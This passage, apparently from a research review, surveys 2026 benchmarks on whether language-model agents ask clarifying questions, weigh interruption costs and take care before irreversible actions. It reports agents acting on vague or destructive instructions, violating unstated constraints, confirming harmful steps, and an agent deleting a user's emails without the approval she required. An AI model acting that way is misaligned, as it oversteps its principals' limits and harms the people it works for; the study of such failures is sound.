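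To give the agent that reason, the developers have to let the user's answers change the weight given to each reward model, and let the agent plan for those changes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that weighs the expected gain from an answer against the burden on the user before it asks a question. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions placed a high burden on the user.

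*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. According to the paper, models without such a signal tend to ask generic, safe questions. But reducing uncertainty isn't enough alone. If the machine treats "timber to sell", "timber to burn" and "trees kept" as separate objectives, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, asking whether timber would be sold or burned yields 0.6 bits of information but doesn't change the choice. The paper therefore also requires that a question be expected to improve the agent's next action.

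### Whether language models ask about what matters

The best test so far of whether a built system acts on its uncertainty is a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent incomplete records and let it question a simulated operator who knew the missing facts. A solver determined which facts changed the best plan. Many of those facts had a "twin", a similar fact that didn't change it. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changed the best routes, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline didn't.

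A fact can change the payoff without changing the best choice. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best blend the same. The agent had no reason to ask about the price, because no plan could avoid the loss.

The solver measured each fact's importance by minimax regret rather than expected gain. This matters little for the twins, which leave the best plan unchanged and so have no value by either measure. (The solver checked this for an agent that knew none of the other missing facts and for one that knew all of them, but not for every case in between.)

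These are the results for the agents' first plans, before anyone told them whether the plan would work:

| Model | Questions per task | Plans that couldn't be carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% |

When the same models received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans failed in this way. So they could often solve the problem once they knew what it was, but they hadn't found that out on their own.

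The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This preference disappeared in 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. These agents ask many questions, but their questions depend only weakly on whether the answer could change the plan, possibly because it is hard to work out which facts matter, even with a solver available.

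Only 9% of the hidden facts changed what the plan should aim for. The rest were facts about the world, such as a road being closed. An agent should treat both kinds as hidden state, but a model might be better at asking about one kind than the other.

A tester who looks only at the final result can miss poor questioning. The agents could revise a rejected plan twice. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is useless, the three that regularly asked questions improved from 0.60–0.82 to 0.42–0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked hardly any, improved from 0.98 to 0.62.

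Agents also seem to ask more readily when they are stuck than when they might be doing something the user wouldn't want. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 computer tasks, and ran five models in four harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools). When the goal was missing, agents completed 14% of the tasks. When the constraints were missing, they completed 78%, but violated a constraint each time.

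Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's result on the complete task. This raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing. An agent that doesn't know a restriction might exist has little reason to ask about it, so people who rely on an agent's questions to protect them from unwanted actions should expect few questions about restrictions.

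### Cost and availability

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying several features together. They removed information from tasks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see which omissions made the agents fail and which they could work around. They then gave the agents a way to ask a simulated user questions.

How often a system asks its user questions isn't by itself a sign of good judgment. On 100 tasks that involved choosing and using software tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Having a user to ask raised each model's success rate by 32 percentage points, though GPT-5.2 asked many more questions. On code repair, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its runs and its success rate didn't improve, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

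The researchers varied how much a question would inconvenience the user by changing how they described the user to Sonnet 4.5. In 300 runs, the model asked 266 questions of a supervisor who was waiting to help, 241 of a user busy with other tasks, and 124 of a busy executive. It averaged about 0.99 questions per run with the supervisor when the missing information was essential, and about 0.22 with the executive when it could work the information out.

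We would expect that pattern from an agent that weighs the value of an answer against the burden of interrupting someone. But the descriptions also included instructions. The supervisor's ended with "Do not guess", and the executive's included an instruction to interrupt only if going ahead would cause a factual failure. The model may therefore have been following these instructions rather than weighing the burden. A cleaner test would describe only how much an interruption would burden the person.

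Availability also includes whether the agent could find the answer without asking. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates preferences that a phone assistant can infer from the user's history from those that only the user can supply. With an added stage that required it to consider asking, the assistant asked many more questions and succeeded at more tasks, but a smaller share of its questions were necessary.

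*AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests whether a system asks for missing information, gets approval and reports when a task is impossible. The best system succeeded on 48.6% of the 516 tasks.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents are more careful when a mistake would be permanent. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions, such as one to delete an old branch of code. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified its target, and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one where mistakes would spread and couldn't be undone.

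The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Moving to shared systems also made mistakes worse, so the comparison doesn't hold the average objective fixed, but worse mistakes should have made even an agent certain that its objective was the average one more careful. A quarter of the instructions named the exact target, and an agent could reasonably act on many of those in either setting, but the difference is tiny even allowing for that.

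The agents acted less often when the target was unclear, but still too often. They acted in 71% of runs when the target was fully named and in about 60% when it was very vague. When they acted on the vaguest instructions, they did the right thing and nothing more only 8.6% of the time. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small or are now old, so current leading models may do better. For example, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that reckless and destructive actions were substantially rarer than in Opus 4.7. Unnecessary refusals were also rarer, so the improvement didn't come just from a general reluctance to act.

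Asking an agent to confirm just before an irreversible step has limited benefit. *SEAM* (2026) paused computer-use agents as they were about to confirm something harmful and asked them to answer "submit" or "stop". They answered "stop" in 29–45% of cases when the fact that made the action harmful was on the current page, and harmful confirmations fell by 17–27 percentage points. When they had read that fact in an email several steps earlier, they answered "stop" in only 2–14% of cases, and harmful confirmations barely changed.

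A Bayesian agent would carry that fact forward in its posterior. These agents could form the right judgment while reading, but that judgment often had no effect when they acted. Something similar may have happened when an agent called OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta, as described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized its conversation history. A designer can avoid depending on the agent's memory by having the software block the deletion until it has a record of the approval.

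### What the behavior reveals about the model

A model that asks questions may have learned to do so as a habit. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, rewarding questions that were relevant and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. This result is useful, but we can't tell from it whether the model assigns probabilities to several possible objectives.

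The same model can also ask questions much more often in one harness than in another. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in its developer's harness and 10.5% in a different one. Huang and colleagues found that average question rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. The instructions were just as unclear in every harness, so something other than uncertainty about the task must affect the rate. A special tool for asking questions may make the model more likely to ask.

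Some agents keep acting after their task description is removed. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description with "xxxx" partway through a task and let models either act or ask for clarification. The models could still keep choosing ordinary actions, as if the earlier steps were enough to determine what to do next.

A system can sometimes act on its uncertainty by habit, however. When the researchers switched off AssistanceZero's search after training, it completed 80.2% of the house, about the same as before. The network had apparently learned to choose well under uncertainty without working through the possibilities each time. For most purposes, a designer needs to know whether the system will act correctly in new situations, and a system relying on habit might do so if it learned from enough varied cases.

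A failed test is also hard to interpret. The model may be uncertain but expect no reply, or be unable to work out which answer would help. It may instead state an assumption and carry on, which is sensible if the user can easily correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore counts stating an assumption separately from asking and from not noticing the problem. A model's internal representations can also have no effect on its actions. According to a system card posted as *claude fable 5*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while its internal activity indicates that it represents them as transgressive.

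A more demanding test is to raise the price of an answer in small steps and record the price at which the agent stops asking. If the tester states the probabilities and values in the garden example, the agent should pay up to 4.6 for a perfect answer, up to 2.32 for a hint that is right 80% of the time, and nothing for one that is right 55% of the time. An agent that just asks whenever the price is low would stop at about the same price for all three. If the most an agent will pay changes by roughly the right amounts, including in unfamiliar tasks with different numbers, the tester has much better evidence that it is weighing what the answer could change.
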